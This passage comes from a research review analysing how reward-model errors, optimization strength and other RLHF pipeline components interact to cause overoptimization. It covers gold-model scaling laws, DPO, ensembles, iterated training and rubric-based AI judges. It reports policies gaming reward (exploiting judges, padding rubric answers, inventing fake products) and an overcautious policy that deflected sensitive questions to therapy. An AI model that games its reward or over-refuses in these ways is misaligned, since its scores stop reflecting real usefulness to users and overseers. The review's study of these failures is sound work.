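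It is harder to say whether the specifications fit together. Someone who knows the theorem can see the problem before training begins, because the reward model's test measures average error over the data, while the optimizer needs accuracy wherever the score is highest. On this reading, the failure is of the same kind as Ariane 5's, where each part suited a different job. But comparing the specifications shows only that a failure is possible. Thousands of reward models have an average error of 0.6%, and most may lead to good policies. Whether this one does depends on where its errors are and how strongly the optimizer maximizes the score, which developers learn by running the pipeline. I would count the design's lack of a guarantee as a mismatch of specifications, and any particular bad policy as an interaction.

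The regrets support this. With an accurate reward model, regret is practically zero at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.02. With the flawed one, it is 5.8% at β = 0.1 and 99.5% at β = 0.02. On the additive scale, the interaction therefore accounts for about 94 of the 99.5 percentage points. The reward error still determines what the failure looks like, since training would not favor emoji without it.

### The worst-case objection

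The definition of safety classifies data as unsafe if a single reward model within the error limit is bad, even if no training run would ever produce that model. Neural networks trained on refusals and plain harmful answers might well generalize correctly to emoji, and then the danger the theorem describes would never arise. Fluri acknowledges in the summary that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how far these failures explain the errors seen in practice. Fluri calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

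The optimizer may also fall short of the adversary's policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied how the policy changes during training rather than where it ends up. In *policy gradient* methods, the family that includes PPO, a response's pull on the policy is proportional to its current probability multiplied by the amount its score exceeds the policy's average. In the emoji example without a KL penalty, the initial average score is 0.606. The pull is therefore 0.6 × 0.394 towards refusals and 0.005 × 0.594 towards emoji answers, which makes the pull towards refusals about 80 times as strong. The emoji policy is still the optimum, but early training hardly moves towards it.

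Shang and colleagues proved a general version. If the reward model errs only on responses that are sufficiently improbable under the starting policy, training on it and training on the true reward produce nearly the same policy for a limited time. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially as that time grows, which means long training runs lose this guarantee. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified kind of policy. They conclude more broadly that the same error can be harmless or harmful depending on the starting policy and the algorithm. A reward model that underrates a common but mediocre answer can even speed up training, because the policy would otherwise get stuck on it. Correcting such an error could make the finished model worse, as with the canceling errors that Wu and colleagues described.

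The protection is also weaker for best-of-n, which needs no gradual path. The chance that at least one response is in the emoji style is 2% with n = 4, 39% with n = 100, and over 99% with n = 1,000. Whenever such a response appears, the reward model picks it.

To answer the objection properly, we would need to know which errors trained networks tend to make. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) makes some progress by analyzing reward models that a neural network learns, and evaluating them by the true reward of the policy optimized against them. Its bounds separate the regret due to learning from the regret due to a mismatched temperature (the counterpart of β). But they hold for an idealized case with Gaussian inputs and a reward that depends on a single direction in them. I think the objection succeeds against anyone who cites Fluri and colleagues as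 evidence that RLHF usually fails. However, it does not restore the guarantee for a developer who reports only an average error.

### Small changes in reward, large changes in policy

The emoji failure required a large error on a rare response. When two responses are nearly tied, a tiny error on common responses can also cause a failure. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes how the optimal policy changes as the reward changes. The value of each action varies smoothly with the reward. In a one-step task, for example, changing every reward by at most 0.001 changes every value by at most 0.001. But the policy picks the action with the highest value, so when two actions are nearly tied, a change that small can switch which one it picks.

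The optimal policy is stable if each situation has exactly one best action and still has one after small changes to the reward, but not if two actions tie for best. Suppose answers A and B both have a reward of 1, and the optimal policy always gives A. Adding 0.001 to B's reward makes B the only optimal answer, so the policy switches completely. If the policy instead divides its probability equally among m tied answers, the same change to one answer's reward makes it jump by (m − 1)/m, where 1 means no overlap between the old and new policies. With ten tied answers, the jump is 0.9.

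Ties should be common in language because many phrasings are equally good. They should be especially common when a program rewards only the final result, since every route to the right answer then gets the same reward. Learned reward models seldom produce exact ties, but noise in their scores can rank one equally good answer above another. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found that many popular reward models distinguished good answers from bad ones well but were highly oversensitive. Grouping their scores into clusters led to better policies in experiments that all started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

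Such jumps make attribution unreliable. Suppose a developer makes two small changes to a pipeline, each adding 0.001 to the reward of a bad answer B. The optimal policy gives the good answer A until B's reward exceeds A's. The table shows how often the model fails.

| A's lead at baseline | Neither change | Either change alone | Both changes | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 0% | 0% | 100% | +100 points |
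| 0.0005 | 0% | 100% | 100% | −100 points |

The failure looks like a pure interaction in the first pipeline, but in the second either change alone seems to cause it. The two pipelines differ only by 0.001 in A's lead, which no developer would notice, and the Shapley values are 50 points for each change in both. A large effect in an ablation is therefore no evidence that the component had a large fault, since almost any change could have changed the outcome near a tie. The ablation correctly shows that the change made a difference, but the difference was large because the rest of the pipeline had produced a near-tie.

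Xu also proved that *entropy regularization*, a bonus for keeping the policy varied, removes the jumps. In a one-step task, the policy then changes by at most the change in reward divided by 2α, where α is the size of the bonus. With α = 0.1, a change of 0.001 in the rewards shifts at most half a percentage point of probability. The drawback is that the policy sometimes gives lower-reward answers. The KL penalty has a similar effect. If A and B start out equally common, an advantage of 0.001 for B at β = 0.1 raises its share from 50% to only 50.25%. At β = 0.0001, the odds become 22,000 to 1 in B's favor. Regularized training therefore makes the policy change gradually with the reward, but the same change in reward has a larger effect as optimization pressure rises.

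How often this happens in real training is less clear. Xu trained versions of a 72-billion-parameter model on prompts about safety, human values and general topics, with a separate reward model for each group. Slightly modifying the safety reward model greatly shifted results on several benchmarks, as did removing about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. This fits the theory, but comparing one trained model with another can't distinguish a policy cliff from ordinary variation between training runs, which Xu says the theory omits. A slight modification to a reward model's training could also have changed some of its scores a great deal.

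### The geometry of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall even though the optimizer does the same thing throughout. The paper represents a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it. There is an angle between the proxy, which is the reward being optimized, and the true reward, and when that angle is zero they rank all policies identically.

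With one prompt and three possible answers, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose the proxy rewards are 0.9 for an honest answer, 1 for a flattering one and 0 for a useless one, while the true rewards are 1, 0.3 and 0. The angle between the two rewards is about 48 degrees. The optimizer starts from equal probabilities and moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

| Point on the path | Honest | Flattering | Useless | Proxy reward | True reward |
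|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Edge of the triangle | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 |

On the first leg, the policy produces fewer useless answers, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. At the edge no useless answers remain, so the policy can raise the proxy further only by replacing honest answers with flattering ones, and true reward falls below its starting value. The reward model overrates flattery by the same amount throughout. Whether this error does harm depends on how far the optimizer has gone and which alternatives remain. An investigator who tested the policy at the edge would therefore approve the reward model.

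Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this picture. Suppose developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. In the triangle, developers following the rule stop training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its initial value. When θ is 48 degrees, that threshold is about 75%. On the second leg the gain is 9% of its initial value, so training stops at the edge, where true reward peaks.

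The rule protects against the worst true reward compatible with the bound, so it can give up reward unnecessarily. If the proxy were perfect but the developers believed that the angle might be as large as 10 degrees, the rule would still stop at the edge, and they would lose about 5% of the achievable reward. The team ran simulations in small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems, with randomly generated rewards. Average losses ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and the stopping rule prevented every fall.

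The results assume a finite set of situations and actions, and an optimizer that roughly follows the steepest path. The rule also needs a correct upper bound on the angle, and if the bound is too low, the protection can disappear entirely. For a language model, developers would have to estimate the angle over an immense number of possible responses. Still, the angle can be large even when the average error is small. In the emoji example, the average error is 0.6% but the angle is about 69 degrees, because the angle ignores how often each response appears in the data. To measure the angle, however, developers would need the true reward of the emoji answers, and with that they could have corrected the reward model directly.

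### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found a case where the KL limit suggested in the previous section offers little protection. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the error is extreme. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero.

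We construct one by moving a small share of the policy's probability, 10/t, to responses that score above t. For any large t, this raises the average score by about 10 points or more. The penalty for moving away from the original policy depends on how rare such responses were under it. The table compares a heavy tail, where the original probability of these responses is 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

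| Threshold t | Share moved | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the gain requires almost no KL divergence as t grows. The policy still behaves like the starting policy 99.999% of the time, so if the extreme scores come from errors, its true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. Training could produce a huge proxy reward and a negligible KL divergence without making the policy meaningfully better. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on its dynamics. The team thinks proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing under an ordinary KL penalty.

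A possible remedy is to penalize *Rényi divergence*, which puts more weight on responses whose probability has increased by an enormous factor. In the heavy-tailed example, the order-2 version rises from 9.2 to 18.4 between the first row and the last, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that limiting Rényi divergence keeps reward inflation finite for a broad family of heavy tails. In the paper's experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept proxy and true reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

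Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward of the optimal policy grow without bound if error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they say it seems to fail in practice. In their example, true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the average. Those errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives true reward back to the average, because the highest scores come from responses with near-average true reward and large errors.

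Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would require 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it cannot rule out rare extremes. If reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails cannot explain the overoptimization researchers have observed. The team suspects instead that a model's errors are related to the true quality of responses, since the responses it overrates most may have features that make them worse.

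## Experiments that optimize against a known true reward

Tracking how true reward rises and falls during training is expensive if people have to rate thousands of responses at every stage of a run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a model in place of human raters.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. In place of human labelers, this "gold" model labeled which response it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90% of these labels, with the rest held out for testing. The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

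The labels in this design are correct by definition, so the design can't detect failures that begin with labelers choosing answers that only look good. Gao and colleagues call this its main limitation. The "true" reward is also only the gold model's score. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Using a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n selected "A sponge" at n = 10, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores for single questions vary like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

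### The two curves

The curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, nobody has to measure the divergence, because it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 1,000 this is 5.9, so d is 2.4. The gold reward gained over the starting policy is

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where the logarithm is natural and α and β are fitted constants. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α describes how much gold reward the first steps of optimization bring, and β how quickly further steps erode the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another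 constant.

Gold reward peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where gold reward equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where gold reward equals βd. Here are the results for α = 1 and two invented values of β.

| β | Best-of-n: d at peak | Gold reward | Reinforcement learning: d at peak | Gold reward |
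|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 10.3 | 3.1 |

Lowering β by a quarter more than doubles the distance d that reinforcement learning can cover before gold reward declines, moving the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106. Beyond the peak, gold reward falls back to its starting level when d reaches e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

Larger reward models had a lower β under both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit reward models of every size. More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one.

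Changing the policy's size had less effect, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but both reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward available at a given divergence. It acted like stopping the run early, although the team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

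### Is the curve a reward-model fault?

Better reward models and less optimization both prevent the decline. The reinforcement-learning formula gives these gold rewards for the two values of β:

| | Moderate optimization (d = 4) | Strong optimization (d = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Worse proxy (β = 0.4) | 1.78 | 0.07 |
| Better proxy (β = 0.3) | 2.34 | 3.05 |

The interaction is about 2.4 points. More importantly, strong optimization lowers gold reward with the worse proxy and raises it with the better one. Some interactions disappear when we switch from probabilities to log-odds, but this one would remain on any scale that keeps the four results in the same order.

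Both proxies improve the policy at d = 4, so the worse one failed only if it was required to withstand stronger optimization. There is still good reason to spend money on better reward models. A perfect proxy could be optimized indefinitely, whereas limiting the optimization only hides the worse proxy's flaw and never yields more than 1.8 points, even with the best stopping point.

Gao and colleagues suggest a division that is more favorable to the reward-model view. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

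variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

points of true reward. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, this is 0.8. Noise of this kind wastes a fifth of the apparent gain at every level of optimization, but it never makes true reward fall. Gao and colleagues connect it with α. They expect that the decline, and most of β, comes from the policy moving to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. On this reading, the wasted fifth is close to a plain reward-model fault, and the decline needs both an inaccurate region and a policy that travels there. They inferred this division from the shape of the curves and did not measure the two parts separately.

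A recent theoretical result makes the dependence between stages explicit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can gain at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

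where p is the fraction of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The minimum makes whichever is scarcer, data or permitted divergence, the bottleneck. With σ = 1 and both quantities equal to 4, the ceiling is 2.8. Doubling either quantity alone leaves it at 2.8, and doubling both raises it to 4, so the whole improvement is an interaction. (Doubling the data term requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.)

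Aouad and colleagues also repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew about as fast as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost as well, but M and its square root clearly did not fit. The team used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored responses but trained no policies, so the result for reinforcement learning remains a prediction.

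### Two reward models from one dataset

Researchers at Anthropic had run a different check in 2022, using real human preferences and no gold model. They split their comparisons in half and trained a "train" reward model on one half and a "test" reward model on the other. They then optimized policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the train model and scored them with test models. The scores agreed at first but diverged later in training, with the test model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust.

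When the two reward models have the same size, they differ only in which half of the data they learned from, and neither half is worse. If the researchers had trained the policy against the other model, that model would presumably have given the inflated scores. The gap therefore reflects errors that the policy found in its own reward model, not that model being worse. This is about as direct a sign of interaction as one can get from real preferences.

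The same check cannot detect errors that both halves share. If the labelers overrate long answers, both reward models will too, and the two scores can rise together while the answers get worse. The researchers acknowledged that correlated failures make the test inconclusive, so a small gap between the scores is weak evidence that a policy is good.

An early version of the same project also overoptimized harmlessness while underoptimizing helpfulness. Its policies answered all remotely sensitive questions with exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. Their harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range. The labelers had been asked to pick the *more* harmful of two answers, so the data contained little information about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like.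 Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Both results came from the same optimizer settings, so the settings alone aren't enough to determine how much optimization is too much.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the decline also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. They studied DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same kind of preference pairs. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

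All three methods overoptimized. As the constraint loosened, the model's win rate in comparisons rose and then fell. With loose constraints, the best results came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was the least affected method. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results don't establish the curve's exact shape.

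Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. DPO still has an implicit reward model in the policy's own probabilities, and one could blame that instead. But this would be a different explanation, because the implicit reward and the policy are the same parameters, so a fault in the reward is also a fault in the policy. The usual explanation, that the policy writes new responses and the reward model scores them wrongly, doesn't apply either, since these methods generate no responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues instead point to how little the preference pairs constrain the policy. Among models of the same size, they also found no visible relationship between how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences and how good the summaries were.

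Gao's gold model both produced the labels and evaluated the outcome, whereas in this experiment people wrote the labels and GPT-4 evaluated the outcome. Some of the decline could therefore come from policies learning human preferences that GPT-4's judgments don't reflect, rather than from overoptimization.

### What repairs reveal

A repair is informative when it reduces the failure while leaving one component unchanged. In a reward-model ensemble, for example, several reward models score each response, and training uses the mean of their scores or, more cautiously, the lowest. If the models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them will not score highly on the others, so the combined score is harder to exploit even though no single model has become more accurate.

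Coste and colleagues (2024) proposed combining ensembles with conservative optimization to reduce overoptimization. Averaging the ensemble's rewards brought only limited improvement in their experiments, according to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of their paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". We would expect this partial success if some errors are specific to each reward model and others are shared by all of them, because an ensemble can average out only the specific ones. The shared errors probably come from the data or the kind of model, so it is more natural to attribute them to a fault in an earlier stage.

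Another way to reduce overoptimization is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million, and proxies of 70 and 160 million. In the first round, gold reward collapsed to below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that level of divergence, although some overoptimization remained and most methods improved little after the third round.

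Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model more data. Training each reward model on only the newest comparisons kept the amount of data the same, and this also prevented the collapse. The Anthropic researchers had made a similar comparison with people as judges. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from their original dataset, and another using an equally large mixture that included comparisons on responses from already optimized policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Both experiments kept the number of labels and the training method the same and changed only the responses being labeled. This suggests that much of the original problem was a mismatch between the reward model's data and the policy's later responses.

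Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of iteration. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay constant, the final gold reward increases by βd log k. In the example above with β = 0.4 and d = 12, four rounds would raise it from 0.07 to 6.7. Wolf's results suggest that this prediction is far too optimistic. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy and adds its full gain, but continuing from the previous policy was the worst choice in Wolf's experiments. Policies that had overoptimized in one round rarely recovered in the next, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the same method of sampling preference data, policies that restarted from the SFT model improved every round. These results don't cleanly refute the formula, because each of Wolf's rounds was long enough to overoptimize,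 while the formula describes several short rounds. An investigator who examined only the last round of a failed run would find a reasonable reward model and an ordinary optimizer, because the damage was already present in the starting policy.

Changing the optimizer's objective can also cause the failure. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which does not keep the policy close to its starting point. They used the same summarization task and model sizes as Rafailov and colleagues. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized with every entropy bonus they tried and did no better than the SFT model, even at low learning rates. With the KL penalty, it trained stably at a learning rate at least ten times as high.

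This seems to conflict with Gao's finding that a KL penalty only acts like early stopping. PPO, which Gao used, already limits how fast the policy changes, which may partly explain the difference. The evidence is also limited because Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once. The 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models were both more stable than the one in between, which may just be variation between runs.

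### AI judges and rubrics

Developers in 2026 often use a language model as the judge, with a rubric for each prompt. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

true reward + bias + noise

and defines reward hacking as a rise in the average bias during training. The judge itself need not change at all for this to happen. If it overrates answers that praise themselves, its average bias rises as soon as the policy writes more of them.

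Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a rise and fall like Gao's with this kind of reward. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. On a separate medical benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science benchmark, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount could not make the curves move in opposite directions, but a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes could, and the team concedes that the curves alone don't rule this out.

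Their fix was to ignore a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. This only stops the policy from relying on any one criterion being rewarded every time. The rubric and the judge are no more accurate, and over many steps the reward favors the same answers on average. The peak gold scores hardly changed, but the later decline was smaller. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on science questions was 57% with the fix and 50% without it. On medical questions the gain was two points. The same judge errors did less damage when the reward for exploiting them was unreliable, so those errors were only part of the cause of the decline.

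In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from flaws in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping all other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models then checked the judge's decisions against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that the panel unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge to a similar extent.

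They then had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid, such as errors.

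The rubric seems to have caused most of the problem, since the judge applied it fairly well but it left out much of what makes an answer good. It did no harm when used to score the original model's answers, because an incomplete list of criteria can rank ordinary answers sensibly as long as nobody is padding them to match the list. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not try the obvious next experiment, which is to test whether rebalancing the rubric would remove the problem.

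The more accurate of Mahmoud's two judges trained the better policy, but greater accuracy doesn't always help. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak score from the gold judge. A reasoning judge saved partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

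If these results hold, the usual test of a reward model can favor the worse one, which is a practical counterpart to the theorems of Fluri and colleagues. But there are reasons to doubt them. The reasoning judges were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be responsible. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family, and may favor the same stories as the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different large model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the supposedly better policy's story in only 42. And in one of the winning configurations, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. Readers probably wouldn't call this good writing, so the policy had probably learned to exploit something that the gold judge and its imitators had in common.

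The same study also shows that strong optimization is not harmful in itself. With a verdict-only judge, there was no overoptimization across the five KL constraints tested. Ratings by the training judge and the gold judge both improved as the constraint loosened, and the loosest constraint gave the highest gold rating.

### Failures that averages hide

All the curves so far are averages over many prompts. Abahana (2026) instead followed 64 individual prompts from one checkpoint to the next in *When RLHF Fails*, using policies about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10 in place of a gold model. The study sorts the changes between checkpoints into six types. Five depend on the proxy reward and the first judge's rating. The sixth, evaluator gaming, depends on both judges' ratings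 and can overlap with the others. The last column gives the counts for the most aggressive setting, PPO without a KL penalty.

| Type | What happens | Cases out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Proxy and judge both rise | 26 |
| Reward hacking | Proxy rises, judge falls | 37 |
| Optimization collapse | Both fall | 27 |
| Proxy under-alignment | Proxy falls, judge rises | 30 |
| Conservative stagnation | Neither changes | 10 |
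| Evaluator gaming | The two judges move in opposite directions | 24 |

In another 126 cases, only one of the two scores changed. The 37 cases of reward hacking make up 14.45% of the total, the highest rate of any setting. In an example the study gives from a different setting, an answer about tax software went from naming real products to recommending "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose, while the judges' ratings dropped from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

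In 3 of 12 settings, the average scores of successive checkpoints showed no reward hacking, but the scores on individual prompts did. In one of these settings, PPO with a KL penalty of 0.03, 9.4% of the individual changes counted as reward hacking. A study that reports only averages could therefore miss an interaction that affects a minority of prompts. Opposite effects similarly canceled out in the captioning system that Nushi and colleagues repaired.

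However, chance could produce much of the headline rate. In the aggressive setting, both scores changed in 120 cases. The proxy rose in 63 of these, and the judge's rating fell in 64. If the two had moved independently, about 34 cases would have combined a rising proxy with a falling rating, and 37 actually did. DPO and SFT models showed no reward hacking, but their scores barely changed, so the types that require a change could rarely have occurred.

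Abahana also trained a simple model to predict reward hacking before it happened, with some success. The strongest predictor was a high earlier rating from the first judge. Chance would again produce this pattern, since an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one. Subtracting a penalty for the reward model's uncertainty lowered the rate of reward hacking from 14.45% to about 11%, but the confidence intervals for the reduction include zero. Rating several answers per prompt at each checkpoint, and repeating the training runs, would show how many of the 37 cases were more than noise.

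## Experiments that swap one component at a time

Most of the gold-model experiments follow one policy as it moves away from its starting point, whereas a component swap compares whole training runs that differ in one part. Researchers train the same starting policy against several reward models, then repeat the comparison from a different starting policy, which extends the earlier two-by-two table to more rows and columns. If the reward models rank in the same order each time, researchers can reasonably call one better than another and attribute a bad result to a bad reward model. If the order changes, a reward model's quality depends on the policy, and rescaling the outcome measure cannot remove that interaction.

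### Reward variance

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are. They define *reward variance* as the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses a given policy writes to a given prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses. Reward variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

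Reward variance matters because, as in the emoji example, the pull towards a response in policy-gradient training depends on both the response's probability and how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If the policy's common responses all score about the same, every pull is close to zero. The training objective is then nearly flat, meaning that small changes to the policy's parameters hardly alter the average reward. The table uses the two earlier answers about frozen rice, of which A is better.

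| How often the policy writes A | Scores of A and B | Reward variance | Pull towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The reward model ranks A above B in every row, so its accuracy is perfect throughout. But scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give a strong signal to a policy that writes A in a quarter of its responses and a very weak one to a policy that writes A in one response out of a thousand.

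Multiplying all scores by 100 would raise their variance 10,000-fold, but this is not an easy fix. The training program estimates each update from a few sampled responses, and larger scores also amplify the noise in those estimates. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling did not change the pattern of their results in preliminary experiments.

### Three theorems about slow training

Razin and colleagues proved three results about how long training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The first gives a minimum time, which grows in proportion to

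1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. This holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. The proof shows that low variance also keeps the objective's higher derivatives small, so a small gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

The next theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest and gets almost every other comparison wrong.

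The last theorem varies the starting policy as well as the reward model. There are two reward models and two groups of starting policies such that each reward model works quickly for one group and arbitrarily slowly for the other. In the proof, each reward model favors a single good response, which one of the groups almost never writes, and scores all other responses equally low. Both groups start with the same average true reward, so neither is simply worse.

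These proofs assume exact gradients, and the two comparisons also assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every complete response. Like the theorems of Fluri and colleagues, the comparisons show that certain reward models exist, but not whether ordinary training produces them. The comparisons also don't apply to best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, no matter how close together its scores are.

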